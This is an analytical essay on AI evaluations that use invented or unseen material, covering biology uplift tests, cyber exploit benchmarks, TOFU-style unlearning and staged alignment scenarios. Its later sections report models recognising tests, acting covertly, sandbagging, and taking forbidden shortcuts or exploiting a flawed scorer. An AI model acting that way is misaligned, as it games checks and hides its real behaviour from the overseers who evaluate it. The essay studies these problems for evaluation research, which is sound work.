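Expert-written questions are harder to look up than textbook ones, but they concern real viruses and methods, and some of this material may have been in a model's training data. Anthropic's biology results include no estimate of how much contamination contributes to the VCT scores. A new set of matched questions, like the one Zhang and colleagues wrote for school mathematics, would help show whether the model still outscores the experts on questions it hasn't seen. Outscoring the experts doesn't show that the model could do the work in a laboratory.

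The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a second test, on methods for working with human pathogens. Biosecurity experts chose the pathogens because someone might use them as weapons, so this test is closer to the actual hazard. It is also less like an invented stimulus, because it measures knowledge of those particular pathogens.

### Harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones

Evaluators can't safely test a design for a dangerous organism by making it, so they may have to grade it by indirect criteria. Anthropic plans to drop one of its automated tests because it increasingly doubts that the scores show whether the model's designs would work. If the task is a harmless substitute, evaluators can check the model's answers against laboratory measurements.

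Anthropic used two such tasks from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with numerical scores but isn't told what the scores measure. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Mythos 5.1 did better than three-quarters of them at design and nine-tenths at prediction. One of its eight attempts at prediction beat the best person.

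The other task uses a harmless virus that carries genes into cells for gene therapy. The model estimates the chance that each of 1,000 altered versions of the virus's outer shell will assemble correctly. With no examples to learn from, Mythos 5.1 did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. No people have taken this test, so there is no human score for comparison.

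Dyno has not published the sequences or goals of the tasks, so Anthropic is confident that the results do not come from contamination. This is a good reason to rule out memorised answers, but the model could still have used background knowledge. The tests shouldn't exclude that knowledge, because people developing a weapon could use it too. By one outside estimate, the people the model was compared with on the RNA task had two to ten times as many resources as it did, so its score may understate what it can do.

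Anthropic calls both tasks necessary but insufficient evidence of the ability to design or predict new biological sequences. They are early steps in a long process, and a model could do them well but fail at later ones.

The experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 on open-ended problems found it much less impressive. It reliably combined and extended published ideas but rarely proposed anything they considered new. It tended to settle on the same design however they phrased the request. It also gave estimates that turned out to be guesses and made mistakes that took expertise to notice. None of the experts rated it as helpful as a world-leading specialist.

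This is the main reason Anthropic gives for placing the model below the second threshold, and it shows that a test can use new material without posing a new problem. The RNA sequences were new to the model, but somebody had already defined the problem and chosen the measure of success. Developing a new weapon would also require choosing a promising problem and recognising a bad plan, and a high score on unpublished sequences is poor evidence of either ability.

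The expert ratings are uncertain too, because the panels were small and the scale was subjective. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it the lowest possible score. Anthropic also used an earlier version of the model for this work, with its safeguards removed to reduce refusals. It suspects that this version had somewhat worse judgement than the released one.

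### Has anyone invented the biology?

There is little evidence from truly invented biology. The closest example in the Mythos 5.1 card is an exercise about protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease, but the disease was a modified form of a real one, and its biology followed the usual rules.

Five biologists, two of them experts in plant disease, were each paired with a specialist in language models and had 16 hours to write a plan. The experts scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best plan from a non-expert beat one expert's on every measure. The experts still caught technical problems that the model had missed. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have done the task without the model, but the card describes no team that worked without it, so the only evidence for the size of the benefit is their own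 estimates.

Exercises for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used other substitutes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of two, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Each had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage exercise and 14 in the rare earths exercise thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. But no bacteriophage report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its minor variations on existing work were.

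None of these exercises changes the rules of biology the way base-9 addition changes the rules of arithmetic. No published test of dangerous biological capabilities seems to do this. Such a test would be easy to make safe. Researchers could describe an imaginary cell with its own chemistry, give the model some experimental results, and ask it to predict others.

Success on these tests would show that the model can reason about an unfamiliar biological system, but it would be weak evidence that its designs would work in real biological systems. Real cells have many properties that nobody has written down, and a model often can't deduce the result of an experiment from a description. Failure would be even less informative about risk, because the model might still know a great deal about real pathogens.

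### Known, planted and unknown software flaws

The comparison is cleaner in cybersecurity because evaluators can usually check an attack by running it on a computer they control. They use three kinds of flaws.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Could the model have seen the answer? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | A flaw that developers have already fixed in real software | Yes, in reports or in the fix itself | Recall may help |
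| Planted | A weakness built into a practice system | Only if someone has published the system or a solution | It may differ from natural flaws |
| Previously unknown | A flaw that nobody has reported | Not the report or the fix | Nobody knows how many there are to find |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses all three to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected companies in April 2026 so they could secure their software. It also distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an attack that exploits it, both of which an attacker needs to do.

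Most of the evidence on exploitation comes from known flaws. In the CyberGym benchmark, for example, the model receives descriptions of 1,507 past flaws and must produce an input for each that crashes the software. A crash counts only if the developers' fix prevents it, which is meant to show that the model used the right flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen such benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

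Some of these tests use software flaws that are less new than they seem. OpenAI runs CVE-Bench, a set of web applications with known flaws, in a "0-day" setting. The term usually describes flaws that the software's developers don't yet know about, but here it means that the model gets neither a description of the flaw nor the source code. The flaw may well be in the training data. Similarly, Mythos Preview successfully attacked all 405 contracts (programs that manage cryptocurrency) in a test set, but real attackers had already exploited all of them between 2020 and 2025.

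Recall is still relevant to risk, because remembered attacks work on the many computers whose owners haven't updated their software. Whether a model is recalling an attack matters more for predicting what it could do to fully updated software. A high score on old flaws may overstate the model's skill there, and comparing it with the model's score on flaws reported after its training ended would be more informative.

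Planted flaws appear mainly in capture-the-flag challenges, where the model must break into a practice system and find hidden text. These challenges are invented stimuli if the evaluators write them and keep them private. But Cybench, one of the benchmarks in the index, takes its 40 challenges from past competitions, and competitors often publish their solutions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also builds simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model improved further on capture-the-flag challenges and significantly on the simulated attacks. Epoch AI reports that the model completed the attack on one of these networks in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. A long attack is harder to recall than the answer to a single challenge, because the model has to respond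 to what it finds in that network.

Finding a previously unknown flaw in real software is the best evidence that a model has done more than recall a report. Mythos Preview found subtle flaws that had survived for years in heavily tested programs. Across 21 organisations, the number of recorded flaws of high or critical severity was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

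The increase does not show how much better the model was than its predecessors. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, so companies were searching much harder. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

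Mythos Preview's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used library for transferring data, which its developers had already searched for flaws with several AI tools. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this to mean that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Curl may also have had few flaws left, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the model would do on software that people have searched less carefully.

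Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly much better at exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is uncertain and may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. The evidence supports that conclusion. To help settle the uncertain part, evaluators could plant, say, 50 flaws in unpublished code, give an old and a new model the same budget, and compare the share that each finds. The planted flaws would need to resemble natural ones, or the models might find them only because they looked out of place.

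### Forgetting authors who never lived

Developers may try to make a model safer by removing hazardous knowledge from it, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning is hard to test on real knowledge because nobody knows everything the model has read on a subject. *TOFU* (2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by using planted facts.

GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each one's life and work. The test then has three steps:

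1. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 questions and answers, so that it learns about every author.
2. They choose some of the authors and apply a method that is supposed to make the model forget them.
3. They ask about the chosen authors, the other authors and unrelated subjects.

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the standard unlearning test for language models. According to the paper, a good method should remove the chosen facts, keep the others, and prevent people from extracting the removed facts indirectly. Because TOFU's authors are invented, researchers can also make an exact comparison by fine-tuning another copy of the model without the chosen authors. The model that has "forgotten" them should behave like that copy. For real hazardous knowledge, researchers would have to repeat the original training without it, which is usually far too expensive.

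A model may stop giving a fact as its answer but still use it in its reasoning. *R-TOFU* (2025) therefore adds written reasoning to all 4,000 questions, so that researchers can look for the removed facts there too. This check doesn't cover reasoning that the model never writes down.

There is little direct evidence on whether methods that remove facts about invented authors would also remove real hazardous knowledge, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A model learns about the invented authors from one small set of questions at the end of its training, whereas it learns biology from a vast number of documents that overlap and support one another. Shi's experiments suggest that facts learned in fine-tuning can also be less connected to the rest of the model's knowledge, which could make them easier to remove.

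The facts in invented biographies are also mostly arbitrary, so a model that loses an imaginary novelist's birthplace can't infer it from other facts. A missing step in a laboratory procedure, however, may follow from chemistry that remains in the model, and developers can't remove all of that chemistry without making the model useless to students and doctors. GPT-3.5 identified a hidden city from distances alone, which shows that a model can infer a fact that its training data never stated.

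TOFU can therefore show that an unlearning method doesn't work. If a method can't make a model forget 20 facts about an imaginary person, it probably can't make it forget virology. A method that passes still needs testing on real knowledge, including after further fine-tuning and with access to the web. Even complete success would only move the model to the third row of the table at the start of this section, where it lacks the facts but may be able to use them if someone supplies them.

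### Invented companies and staged temptations

Evaluators also invent scenes to learn what a model chooses to do. They may cast it as an assistant at a fictitious company and give it a chance to deceive its managers or misuse its access. An invented scene is safe and easy to repeat, but the model may notice that it is invented. Noticing this doesn't change what ability a question about Derek Veylan measures, but it may distort a test of honesty, because the model might behave better than usual if it suspects a test, or worse if it thinks nothing real is at stake.

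In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions, and asked each model several questions about where a transcript came from. AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

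These scores don't measure how often models recognise a test while taking it. The models were told that some transcripts might be tests, whereas a model working on a task may never consider the possibility. Many of the tests were also short exam questions, which are easier to recognise than a well-written scene at an invented company. All the models judged real conversations with Claude more natural than those with other models, so a collection with more Claude conversations would give different scores.

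Models sometimes mention a test without being asked. Li and colleagues cite two examples. In 2025, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. In 2026, according to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had seen. It named Apollo in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning staged temptations.

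A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for a direction in the internal activity of six open models that separates tests from real conversations. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer. But when given 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, each model showed no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of its replies. Prompts that produced the most test-like internal activity were hardly more likely than others to lead to a comment about testing.

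The internal signal may reflect something other than awareness of a test. The honesty questions differed from the real conversations in topic and style, so a direction that responds to style would also separate them. Heidari and colleagues found that pushing a model's activity towards the test side made it mention tests more often, which suggests that the direction is related to testing. Their result is still a good reason not to conclude that a model was fooled just because it didn't mention a test.

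### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

The best evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which models worked on a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs, and in 53% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a behaviour test. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34% without that line to 7% with it.

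The result comes from one task, which peralice chose because it had been the most revealing in earlier work, and the post calls the findings tentative. Being told about a test is also different from noticing one, and the model may have read the added line as a hint to behave well. But the drop is large. Fable 5.2 had also taken almost no shortcuts in most of the other staged tasks, but it took one in an ordinary programming benchmark with a flaw in its scoring, so its good record on staged tasks may not carry over to other work.

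Anthropic's figures for the underlying model are hard to interpret. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company used internal readings to judge whether a model treated an audit as a test and let that belief affect a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the system card doesn't say whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 had reported much more talk of testing than in earlier models but only modest effects on behaviour.

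Experiments on open models have tried to isolate the effect of mentioning a test by editing the models' written reasoning. In one comparison of eight models, a sentence about being tested made almost no difference to answers on safety, alignment, moral and political questions when it was inserted a third of the way through the reasoning. The same kind of sentence had larger effects at the very start, such as making models less likely to take a political position. This suggests that a model may often settle on its answer before it mentions the test.

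The purpose a model attributes to a test also affects its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compared two kinds of remark in Qwen3-32B's reasoning about potentially harmful requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it suggested that the user was testing its limits. Inserting such remarks shifted compliance in the expected direction in 10 of 11 cases. The result may not hold widely, because Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the effect on safety questions in the comparison of eight models.

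A small average can also hide opposite effects. If half of a model's remarks about being tested make it more cautious and half make it more compliant, the average change will be close to zero. Muse Spark acted covertly and underperformed on purpose in scenarios it had identified as tests, so recognising a test does not always improve behaviour.

Uncertainty about these effects has already kept evaluators from reaching some conclusions. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. This was reasonable, because good behaviour in a scenario the model has recognised as a test shows that it can behave well, but not that it would do so elsewhere.

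More realistic scenes might help, and it may be better to start with the task than with extra detail about the company. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, the plausibility of the task affected recognition of the test more than the realism of the setting did. An unfamiliar company may seem plausible to an assistant because most real companies are obscure, but it may seem less plausible that the first email of the day contains both a secret and an opportunity to misuse it.

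Another approach is to take a real conversation, remove the last reply, and have the model under test write a new one. When Li and colleagues tried this, traces of the model that had written the original conversation still affected how test-like the conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. Real conversations also seldom contain the dangerous opportunities that led evaluators to invent scenes.
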